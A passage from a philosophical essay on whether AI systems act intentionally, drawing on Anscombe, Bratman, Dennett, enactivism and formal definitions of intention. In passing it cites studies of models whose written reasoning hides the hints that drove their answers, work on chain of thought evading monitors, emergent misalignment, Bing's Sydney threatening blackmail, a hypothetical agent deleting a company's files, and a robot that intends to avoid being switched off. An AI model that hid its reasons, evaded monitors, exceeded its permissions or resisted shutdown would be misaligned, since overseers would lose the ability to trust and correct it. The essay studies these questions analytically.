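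She can also reject it by saying that she only noticed the press by observing it. Anscombe thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without observation. In her best-known illustration, a man goes round a shop with a list of what to buy, while a detective follows him and records what he takes. If the man's list has butter on it and he puts margarine in his basket, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record.

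Probably the main difficulty for this account is Davidson's example of someone who presses hard with a pen to make ten carbon copies at once. He doesn't know whether the tenth copy is legible, but if it is, he has made it intentionally. Defenders of Anscombe can reply that he knows without observation that he is trying to make ten copies, or that he is in the middle of making them, although he has to look to find out whether he has succeeded. This reply works better for some descriptions of an action than for others. The participants in Fourneret and Jeannerod's experiment knew that they were drawing a straight line but not that they were steering left, so on Anscombe's view they drew the line intentionally but didn't steer left intentionally.

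Of the four accounts, Anscombe's comes closest to requiring a sense of agency, but she was describing knowledge, not a feeling that accompanies the movement. She compared this knowledge to knowing the position of one's limbs, which people can usually state without inferring it from a separate sensation. In Grünbaum and Christensen's terms, it is more like an ability than a felt quality.

A language model can readily answer "Why?" with a sensible reason, whether or not that reason had any effect on what the model did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain kinds of intention behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. If they are right, the model's output isn't an answer, only text that we read as one. Their argument can't settle whether models have intentions,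 because it takes the absence of the relevant intentions as a premise.

An easier question to study is whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually led to the answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can test its faithfulness by changing something that should affect the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

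In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models several worked examples before each multiple-choice question and reordered the options so that the correct answer in the examples was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong. In these cases they argued for the wrong answer in their reasoning and almost never mentioned the pattern. In Davidson's terms, the stated reasons rationalised the answer but didn't cause it, or at least left out a major cause.

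Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only about 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%.

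*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with the calculation inside the model. One pathway estimated the total, while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from human text, and learned to do the sum in a different way.

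These results don't show that written reasoning generally has no effect on a model's answers, because the hints were easy to use without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish reasoning that merely rationalises an answer from reasoning that the model needs in order to compute it. If a task is too hard for the model to do without intermediate steps, it has to write those steps somewhere in the text, which makes it much harder to hide what it is doing. The working behind a difficult proof may therefore deserve more trust than a model's explanation of why it chose option (A), which may deserve little.

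Humans would fail some of these tests too. For example, the people in Wenke, Fleming and Haggard's experiment didn't mention the ease of choosing that seems to have affected their ratings, but we don't conclude that they acted unintentionally. Unfaithful explanations are evidence that a model doesn't know its reasons, but someone can know what she is doing and be wrong about why she is inclined to do it.

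Anscombe's other condition is harder for a language model to meet. A model that describes what it has just written could be relying on some internal trace of having produced the text, or it could be reading the text, which would be a kind of observation. Experiments on whether models disown words that someone else inserted into their turn partly test this difference.

### Bratman: commitments that settle what to do

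Davidson at first tried to explain acting intentionally without treating intention as a separate state of mind. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argued that this account leaves out intentions about the future. People make plans, usually incomplete ones, and the intentions in those plans guide their thinking in ways that desires don't. Someone who intends to do something has settled on doing it and can stop deliberating about whether to, but still has to work out how, and rules out options that conflict with it.

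Suppose, as in one of Bratman's examples, that a man can stop at one of two bookshops on his way home but not both, and that his beliefs and desires favour neither. Once he has decided on the first shop, he has to work out which road to take, and he will turn down a lift that would take him past the second. He doesn't weigh up the shops again at every corner. None of this requires him to feel anything, and if he decides the night before, he still has that intention while he is asleep.

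It is harder to say why he should stick to the plan. If his reasons still favour the first shop, the intention seems to add nothing, because he would go there anyway. If they now favour the second, sticking to the plan seems irrational. Bratman replies that people have limited time and attention and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. A habit of not reconsidering without good cause is therefore reasonable, even if it sometimes leads to a worse choice. This reply is convincing for humans. An AI system that could deliberate afresh with almost no time or effort would have less need of intentions in this sense, although it would still need to coordinate with others.

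Although a language model produces one token at a time, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to look ahead when it writes rhymes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to write the second line without looking ahead and choose a rhyme only at the end. But they found patterns of activation that stood for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

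When the researchers then suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the pattern for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led sensibly up to "green" but no longer rhymed. The pattern at the line break therefore helped cause both the last word and the words leading up to it.

Later studies suggest that such planning varies considerably between models. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, completed the same kind of poem by improvising. On programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even on similar tasks. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of several sizes on cases where a later word determines an earlier one. For instance, a model that is going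 to write "accountant" has to write "an" before it rather than "a". The larger models were better at this, and some had internal features for the coming noun that caused them to choose the right article. On rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

The planned rhyme meets some of Bratman's requirements for an intention. It guides the steps towards an end and rules out words that don't lead there. But at the line break both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, which looks more like a shortlist than a decision. The plan also lasts for only one line of verse. A settled intention should lead the model to keep to its plan even if a better rhyme came up halfway through, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would.

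Another worry is that the pattern might be a forecast rather than an intention. A language model predicts text, so a representation of "rabbit" could be a prediction that the line will end with that word. An agent normally revises a forecast to fit the facts but acts on an intention to change them. When "green" was inserted, the model rearranged the line to suit the word, which is more like acting on an intention. But forecasts and intentions may not be distinct in a system that writes by predicting, because it tends to write what it predicts.

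According to an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *Iwan Williams*, the philosopher's paper *Intention-like representations in language models?* asks whether models have internal states that resemble intentions as opposed to beliefs. It looks for features such as planning and a directive function, which means that a state serves to bring something about rather than describe it. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) cites Williams among those who argue that models can form something like intentions. The qualifier "something like" is about right on the present evidence. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* warns that a search inside models for beliefs, desires and intentions is too fragile unless researchers also study how the models behave in different settings. For example, a feature that steers how a model writes one couplet may not play a similar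 role in a contract negotiation.

Intentions also have to last, and it isn't obvious what lasts in a language model. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one run of the network to the next, and that this is too little for any subject to persist. Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks attention, which lets the network draw on earlier parts of the text. For each token, every layer stores keys, which index information, and values, which contain it. When the network processes a later token, it compares a query with the stored keys and retrieves the values whose keys match best. Llama 3 70B stores 8 key-value pairs per token in each of its 80 layers, so a prediction made after 100 earlier tokens draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 pairs.

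In the planned rhyme, for example, "rabbit" influences the line before the word appears in the transcript. Birch could answer that the stored numbers are only a saved calculation, because the same network could work them out again from the text if somebody deleted them. But a person's brain might also reliably form the same plan again from the same evidence, and nobody would say that she therefore had no plan.

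AI agents can also keep their plans in ordinary text. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues filled a simulated town with 25 characters run by a language model. Each character had a written memory and wrote a plan for the day, which it broke into smaller steps and revised in response to events. The researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited others, who passed on the invitation, and several turned up at the right time.

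The party was the researchers' idea, which is typical. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), Chai and Railton observe that humans still set most of the goals of today's AI systems, which are free mainly to choose sub-goals and carry out plans. On Bratman's account, this doesn't count against their having intentions, because an employee can commit herself to a plan that her manager thought of. But a written plan is an intention only if it functions as a commitment, so a to-do list that the system ignores whenever something else comes up doesn't qualify.

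### Dennett: being predictable as a rational agent

Dennett started from how people predict a system's behaviour, and distinguished three ways of doing so. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that the system will do what it was built for, as people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett claimed that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in enough detail really does have beliefs and desires.

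His favourite example was a chess computer. Someone playing against it can't follow its calculations, and she can't predict its next move just from knowing that it was designed to play chess. But if she assumes that it wants to win and that it can see her queen is undefended, she can predict that it will take the queen.

The condition may seem far too easy to meet. *Agents and Philosophy* points out that one can describe even a thermostat as wanting the room to reach a certain temperature. Dennett himself imagined describing a lectern as believing it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there, a description that predicts its behaviour perfectly. He replied that this description is useless because anyone could already predict that a lectern would stay put, and that ascribing beliefs has to reveal a pattern that other ways of predicting would miss. He was willing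 to accept that a thermostat has something like very simple beliefs and that it differs from a person only in degree.

Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, explains why the standard of rationality matters. One can make sense of any behaviour at all by ascribing strange enough beliefs and desires, so the strategy only has content if it specifies what the system ought to believe and do. He describes research by his student Khurram Yamin that does this for simple decisions. If a belief sums up everything a model has to go on, then once we know the belief, the truth should tell us nothing more about what the model will do:

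P(action | belief, truth) = P(action | belief)

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of infection, and 30 of them are in fact infected. If it recommends antibiotics for 40% of the infected and 40% of the rest, it passes. If it recommends them for 60% of the infected and 20% of the rest, it must be using information that the 30% leaves out, so the 30% doesn't capture everything it believes. Wilder reports that language models, especially strong ones, come close to meeting such conditions. By contrast, Stone's *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* describes an argument by Vincent Zhang and Daniel Stoljar that systems like ChatGPT don't think, because thinking requires rational responses to evidence and these systems don't respond that way.

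Interpretationism, the family of views that includes Dennett's, doesn't require any experience of control. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that it doesn't require consciousness either. This makes it unusually favourable to AI. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as accepting that if the view is correct, language models plausibly have beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a related argument about the character in Park's simulated town, whose behaviour tended to bring about a successful party given what she had observed. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the other two stances hardly help a user get a useful answer from a model. Knowing that it runs on graphics cards or predicts tokens doesn't tell the user how to phrase a request.

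Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman work out the view in most detail in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). As Beckmann and Butlin summarise it, a good interpretation must predict behaviour accurately, predict a lot of it, and be simple enough to use. Goldstein and Lederman conclude that no interpretation of a model as a whole meets these criteria, because the same weights produce love letters for one user and legal threats for another, and no simple set of beliefs and desires covers all their output. They look for a narrower entity whose behaviour is coherent, but warn against choosing one that is too narrow. If each reply had its own beliefs and desires, any interpretation would fit, so none would help predict the next reply.

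One objection is that the model is only playing a part. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) recommends describing chatbots this way to avoid treating them as people. The training text contains many novels, scripts and interviews, and a model draws on them to continue the character that the conversation has set up. If the conversation resembles a love triangle, the model may play the rejected lover. An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want to kill Duncan, so we shouldn't assume that the model wants what its character wants.

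We say that an actor playing Macbeth has no desire to kill Duncan, since other desires predict his behaviour better. He will stop the scene if the theatre catches fire, and he goes home afterwards. An interpretationist would accept the same conclusion about a language model if some underlying set of desires predicted its behaviour better than the character's did. Without such evidence, the character's beliefs and desires are the best ones to ascribe to the model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) take roughly this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that models learn to simulate many characters during pre-training, that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, and that people can best understand a conversation with an AI assistant as a conversation with that character. Unlike a killing on stage, role play by an AI agent can also have real consequences, for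 example if an agent playing a thief transfers somebody's money.

A different objection is that a model's goals shift too easily. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes the personalities of language models as highly fluid. Its example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 took on an alter ego called Sydney, declared love for users and threatened blackmail. Wilder asks whether a model that adopts incompatible personas is a platform simulating several agents, or a single agent whose inconsistencies show that it has no coherent beliefs.

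But the shifts follow patterns. Beckmann and Butlin discuss emergent misalignment, in which developers train a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and it then behaves malevolently in unrelated conversations. The new behavior is fairly coherent, so an observer could predict much of it by ascribing bad intentions to the new persona. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that three candidates for the owner of a model's beliefs and desires are worth taking seriously. One is the model as it runs in a single conversation. The other two involve the persona, either within one conversation or as something the same model can take up in many.

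Whether an AI system did something on purpose can depend on whether we treat the agent as the model in one conversation or the model across all its conversations. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's files to free up storage for its task, but the same model would have refused to do so in most other conversations. The deletion served the agent's goal in this conversation, but it may not have served any goal that the model has across all its conversations. Researchers therefore have to decide which behaviour belongs to the agent before they apply a formal test of intention.

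## Whether agency needs life, commitment or consciousness, or comes in degrees

Asking which behaviour belongs to the agent assumes that there is an agent. Some philosophers deny that language models are agents, because they think an agent must maintain itself as living things do, be committed to its actions, or have conscious experiences. Others think that agency comes in degrees, so a system can have some agency but much less than people have.

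### Systems that maintain themselves

According to enactivism, minds arise from what organisms do in their surroundings, rather than from computation on internal symbols. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) give an enactive account of agency. They start from the idea, common to most definitions, that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they derive three conditions that they consider jointly sufficient for agency.

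The individuality condition requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium does this by constantly producing its own parts, including its membrane. A desk, a pen and a lamp, by contrast, form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent can't depend on an observer to draw its boundary, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer, and so on. But this regress shows only that some agents must draw their own boundaries, so it doesn't rule out artificial agents whose boundaries are drawn by people.

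The condition of interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the source of its activity. It isn't enough to ask who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still acting. Statistical influence doesn't work well either, since gravity dominates the path of someone who dives off a cliff as much as that of someone who falls. Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent changes the conditions under which it interacts with its environment. In slightly simplified notation:

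dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during some period T

Here S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that shape how they affect each other. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. In the third, the agent's state changes p, which is part of Q. For example, the diver's muscles replace the conditions of standing on rock with those of free fall.

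A muscle spasm at the cliff's edge could do the same, so the account also needs a normativity condition. The activity must be able to succeed or fail by a norm that comes from the system itself. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. A bacterium that swims away from sugar does fail, because it needs sugar to go on existing. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases:

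| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction serve its own norm? | Is it acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

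The woman whose finger a machine pushes would fail the asymmetry condition, like the kitten.

A norm of survival can't explain everything people do on purpose, since a hunger striker acts against her body's needs. Enactivists can reply that habits also form a network that sustains itself through action and creates its own norms. A philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right is partly maintaining her identity as a philosopher. Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that agency isn't restricted to living organisms, so on their account a machine that maintains itself in some other way could be an agent.

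### Language models on the three conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply this enactive account to language models. They think models clearly fail two of its three conditions and partly fail the third. They accept that models can comfortably count as agents on a different view, in which having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world.

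Models fail the individuality condition because people build and maintain them. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text being processed, the operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. But dependence on others can't by itself rule out agency, since a patient on life support can still sign a letter intentionally. An enactivist would have to reply that the patient's cells, unlike a computer's chips, still produce and repair themselves.

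Models fail the normativity condition because nothing they do puts their existence at risk and their goals come from a formula that developers use to score outputs in training. Barandiaran and Almendros add that models can find errors in their earlier output when asked but don't notice them unprompted. This is no longer generally true, since models trained to reason at length often correct a step without being asked. But these corrections would not satisfy an enactivist if the standard of correctness still came from the developers.

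Of these conditions, asymmetry is the one models come closest to meeting. A model responds to prompts, but it also takes its own output as input. With memory, tools and written plans, it can shape much of what it later responds to. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that this makes it less passive. For example, an AI agent that fails to find a file and decides where to look next does more than react to its user.

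Engineers could try to supply the missing conditions. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) proposes giving a software agent a cryptographic key as a lasting identity, but claims only that this provides individuality. Adding a rule that halts the agent under certain conditions would not give it a norm of its own, because the agent doesn't produce the organisation whose survival sets the norm. Even the claim about individuality is doubtful, because the key exists whatever the agent does, whereas a bacterium maintains its membrane through its own activity. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a more hopeful case for reinforcement learning, which, unlike supervised learning, makes evaluation part of the system's continuing interaction with its environment. But developers usually still choose what to reward.

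Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model is an "interlocutor automaton", or a "library-that-talks": a machine that can hold a conversation without supervision but doesn't set its own norms. Its text has the structure of purposeful human writing, and training keeps that text within bounds people find sensible, but on their view the model has no purpose. Users partly create the impression that somebody is there, much as people can imagine a conversation with an absent friend.

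Barandiaran and Almendros also think such systems can change a person's sense of agency. When a program completes a writer's sentence, the words may seem to be hers although she didn't write them. They call this "midtended" agency, because the intention forms partly in the writer and partly in her exchange with the program.

### Borrowed meaning and unowned commitments

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, objects to treating language models as morally responsible. The objection doesn't depend on whether models are alive. The argument runs:

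1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to take its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the ability to take actions as their own, so they lack this free will.
5. Therefore, language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

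Intrinsic intentionality is aboutness that doesn't depend on anybody else's interpretation. When somebody sees a dog and thinks it is in the yard, the thought means something to her. A thermometer's reading of 22°C has only derived, or borrowed, intentionality, because it is about the temperature only thanks to the people who made and use the thermometer. Keshet thinks a model's output, like the thermometer's reading, has only derived intentionality.

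The first premise is plausible, since we blame someone who deceives a friend but not someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. But a toddler can take a biscuit on purpose without being morally responsible, so the requirements for intentional action may be much weaker than those in the argument. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that models never act intentionally.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Keshet is right that drawing a token at random is not a choice. But if a model gives "yes" a probability of 98% and "no" 2%, the computation before the draw explains why the answer is nearly always "yes", and the draw explains only the occasional "no". If there is anything like a choice, it is in that computation. Developers can also remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, which would hardly turn a system that can't choose into one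 that can. Barandiaran and Almendros, who also deny that models are agents, point out that one can describe the brain as a collection of random processes too. They think what matters is how a system organises such processes.

Keshet also describes training as predicting the next token in human text, and says that models don't sample during training. That fits pre-training but not reinforcement learning. Barandiaran and Almendros explain that developers trained DeepSeek-R1 by letting it produce different chains of reasoning and rewarding the better ones. A model trained this way learns from its own output, though this doesn't show that the output means anything to it.

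*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* discusses Steffen Koch's view that names in a model's output refer to people and things through chains of communication that lead back to whoever wrote the training data. The essay rejects this view and explains reference by the designers' intentions instead. On either view, a model's sentences have meaning and can be true or false, even though that meaning comes from people.

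Content that a system got from elsewhere may still belong to that system. A student who knows of Aristotle only from her teacher depends on other people to refer to him, but her thoughts about Aristotle are still hers. Dennett made a more radical version of this point in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987). He imagined someone who hibernates for centuries and builds a robot to protect him during that time. If the robot's goals are borrowed because its designer built it to keep him alive, then human goals seem borrowed too, because natural selection shaped us in ways that preserve our genes. If human thoughts can nevertheless be about things in their own right, then a history of design or training doesn't rule this out for a machine.

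This reply shifts the question from where the content came from to how the system uses it, but it doesn't show that any existing model has intrinsic intentionality. Keshet says that a thermometer with a wrong reading is malfunctioning, not mistaken. An AI agent that expects a file in one folder, finds the folder empty and looks elsewhere seems closer to having been mistaken, because it uses the evidence to correct its expectation.

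Keshet would answer that the expectation still has no meaning for the agent. If "for the agent" means that the agent consciously understands the expectation, the argument requires consciousness, and Keshet hasn't defended that requirement. If it means that the expectation plays the right part in guiding and correcting what the agent does, then some AI agents may meet the requirement. Functionalists identify mental states by their causal roles. Keshet replies to them that producing the same outputs as a person isn't enough, but most functionalists also care about what happens inside the system.

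The charge that models don't own their commitments is stronger. Commitment here means both sticking to a plan, as in Bratman's account, and being answerable for what one has said or done. Keshet gives the example of a model that says in one context that people ought to keep their promises, later justifies breaking them, and can't reconcile the two. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) thinks that models are good at following the norms of a language but entirely incapable of taking responsibility under them.

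"Entirely" may be too strong. When a user points out a contradiction, a model can withdraw one of the claims and stick to the correction for the rest of the conversation. But without some form of memory, the correction has no effect on its next conversation. It is also hard to say how anyone could hold the model itself to account, since users or the company that runs it bear the consequences of a broken promise.

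### Acting without experiences

Perhaps consciousness is what makes a reason somebody's own. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* points out that if any internal calculation of outcomes counted as acting for reasons, motor processes in the brain that a person can neither experience nor reflect on might count as intentional actions. One example is the steering that people in Fourneret and Jeannerod's experiment didn't notice. Another is a sleepwalker opening a door and walking round a chair, since she seems to lack the awareness that would make these movements intentional.

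But she is probably also cut off from much of what she knows and cares about, so a good reason to stop might have no effect on her. The participants similarly couldn't draw on their steering corrections when they described their movements. Perhaps an intentional action needs reasons that connect with the rest of what an agent believes and wants, whether or not the agent has experiences. These human cases can't settle the matter, because consciousness and this kind of connection usually occur together in people.

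Dung leaves consciousness out of his account of agency. He argues that consciousness is so hard to study that including it would make every claim about agency equally contestable, and that agency can explain differences between systems that consciousness doesn't. These are good reasons to define a useful concept this way, but they aren't evidence that an unconscious system could act intentionally. Dung accepts that it remains an open question whether one could.

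Companies are the most familiar possible example of agents without experiences. They sign contracts, pursue profits and change their plans, although few people think that a company feels anything over and above what its members feel. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups really are agents, and that we can't simply read a group's attitudes off those of its members. Suppose a company will build a factory only if demand will grow and it can afford the loan. Its three directors disagree:

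| Director | Will demand grow? | Can the company afford the loan? | Should it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each reason separately and acts on the results, the company will build the factory, even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. The decision follows from the two reasons the company has accepted, but only one director accepts both.

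This is good evidence that an agent's decision need not match the conscious judgement of most of its members. It is weaker evidence that agency can exist without any consciousness, because conscious people carry out every step. Someone could also say that "the company decided" is only shorthand for what the directors did under their rules.

The enactive account faces a similar difficulty. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that groups can meet its three conditions without being alive as wholes, but only because their members are alive. She argues the same for a person closely coupled with a device, such as a smartphone. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, describes a language model and its user as a collaborative agent, in which the user supervises by writing prompts and judging the results. All these cases include conscious,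 living people, so they don't show what a machine could do on its own.

These examples also make it harder to say where an agent ends. Tomczyk discusses Fred Cummins's suggestion that if we treat the kitten and its mother as one system, the source of the kitten's movement lies inside that system, which then meets all three conditions. Whether there is an agent in this case seems to depend on where the observer draws the boundary, which the individuality condition was meant to prevent.

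Courts can treat a system as having acted intentionally without settling any of these questions. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes that they treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without attributing consciousness or personhood to the system. This could help a court decide who must pay for a harm, but a legal classification isn't evidence that the system intended anything.

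### Five dimensions and a threshold

Dung thinks that no single requirement captures agency. He proposes five dimensions, each of which allows for degrees:

- Goal-directedness is the tendency to seek or maintain certain states despite disturbances. A higher form requires the system to work out the value of an action from its likely outcomes.
- Autonomy is the ability to start acting without somebody else's intervention. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
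- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without somebody else acting as a go-between.
- Planning requires a learned sensitivity to what an action makes possible later, and increases with how far ahead the system can plan.
- Intentionality, in Dung's use, means acting for reasons. He considers it sufficient for a system to have beliefs and to be able to reflect on its reasons, and endorse or revise them.

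A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, has little efficacy but scores high on the other four dimensions, a difference that a single scale would not show.

Dung himself discusses bacteria and chatbots. His definitions also suggest rough places for a thermostat and an AI agent that uses tools:

| Dimension | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chatbot without tools | Tool-using AI agent |
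|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Borderline: it keeps a room near a set temperature | Minimal: it seeks food and avoids harm | At least minimal | Higher: it can try another route to a result when one fails |
| Autonomy | Very low: it runs unprompted but learns nothing | Minimal: it moves by itself | Very low: it waits for a prompt | Moderate: it needs a task but can then take many steps alone |
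| Efficacy | Low: it switches the heating on and off | Minimal: it changes its surroundings directly | None: a person has to act on its text | Moderate: it can change files or send messages, often under supervision |
| Planning | None | None | Some, if reinforcement learning shaped it | More: it can carry out long sequences of steps |
| Intentionality | None | None | Disputed | Disputed |

On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another overall if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The tool-using agent has more agency than the chatbot if it scores no lower on intentionality. Neither the bacterium nor the chatbot ranks above the other overall, because the bacterium scores higher on autonomy and efficacy while the chatbot may be better at planning. These rankings depend on which dimensions are used, and adding one could undo them. *A three-dimensional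 typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), for instance, uses three dimensions instead of Dung's five.

A common objection to a profile of scores is that it avoids the question of whether something is an agent at all. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, raise it against John Symons and Syed Abumusab, who also prefer to describe agency in dimensions and degrees. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think having some agent-like qualities differs in kind from being an agent, and that this difference affects how we should treat a system. They distinguish relying on machines from trusting people, and say we should keep fail-safes in place if a model only resembles an agent.

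Dung does have a threshold, since he says that a system without minimal goal-directedness isn't an agent. This rules out a table, and also a pocket calculator, because a calculator has no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining. But bacteria and chess programs pass the threshold, so we can't use it to decide which systems to trust. The threshold also isn't sharp, and a thermostat is a borderline case. It maintains a state despite disturbances, but someone who knows how it works gains little by ascribing a goal to it.

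Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose a stricter threshold that requires neither life nor consciousness. An agent's goals and actions must depend on its surroundings, the ways it can interact with them, and what it has learned and done. Its actions must also change these factors. In 2024, they judged that language models were not yet agents by this standard. They suggested combining the memory of the characters in Park's simulated town with tools like those of Coscientist, an AI system that designs and runs chemistry experiments. Developers now routinely give AI agents both memory and tools, so some current systems may come closer to the threshold.

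Even if we had a clear threshold for agency, we still wouldn't know which agents to trust. Banks require two signatures for large payments because human agents make mistakes and steal. An AI system that plans well and acts directly on the world may need more fail-safes than a thermostat. To decide how to supervise such a system, it is more useful to know its scores on planning and efficacy than whether it counts as an agent. But if an AI agent deletes a company's files, we may also want to know whether it did so on purpose. High scores for planning and efficacy would show only that it could have planned and carried out the deletion.

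## Inferring an AI system's intentions from its behaviour

An investigator could test whether an AI agent deleted a company's files on purpose by asking what would have made it leave them alone. If it would have kept the files when there was plenty of free storage, it presumably deleted them to free up storage. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of question into a formal definition of intention. In its simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be at least as good for the agent as the one it chose, were that outcome guaranteed under the other action too.

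### The arsonist's reasons

In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. He knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, and it does. Suppose the insurance pays him 100, the fire costs him 20, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage then pays 80 and leaving it alone pays 0. To find out what he intended, we guarantee one result at a time, even if he doesn't start the fire:

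| What happens even without the fire | Burning pays | Not burning pays | Did Bob intend this result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He gets the insurance money | 80 | 100 | Yes |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 80 | 0 | No |

If the money were coming anyway, Bob would no longer want to burn the garage, so the money was his reason. If the car were doomed anyway, he would still want to burn it, so the loss of the car was a side effect. In symbols, an agent that does *a* intends outcome *o* if, for some alternative *a′*:

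U(a) ≤ U(a′ with o guaranteed)

Here U is the payoff the agent expects.

The definition also covers the means to an end, as Bratman's account of planning requires. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, run the espresso machine and avoid being switched off. The robot could skip any step whose outcome was guaranteed, so it intends all of them. It therefore intends to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it that goal.

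The payoffs are those the agent expects, given its beliefs. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't believe the pedestrian was his uncle, so he had no reason to run him over and didn't intend the death.

Davidson's climber is a harder case. If the other man's weight were going to disappear anyway, holding on would be just as good for him. So if we treat the loosening as something he chose, then by Ward and colleagues' definition he intended to be rid of the weight, although his grip slipped only because he was nervous. Their definition identifies an agent's reasons once we have established that it made a choice, and they don't claim to explain what makes an action intentional.

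### Several reasons, and luck

The simple version fails when an agent has several reasons and none is decisive. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. As a side effect, the charity signs her up for its newsletter. The donation costs her 10 and each of the three benefits is worth 8, so donating is worth 24 − 10 = 14. If any one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she donated, not donating would be worth only 8. She would still donate, so by the simple version she intended none of the benefits.

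Ward and colleagues therefore allow us to guarantee a set of outcomes, provided that no smaller part of the set would have been enough. Guaranteeing any two of the benefits makes not donating worth 16, which is more than 14, but guaranteeing only one doesn't raise it above 14. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a pair, so Alice intended all three. The newsletter doesn't belong to any such set, because we could drop it from any set without changing the result.

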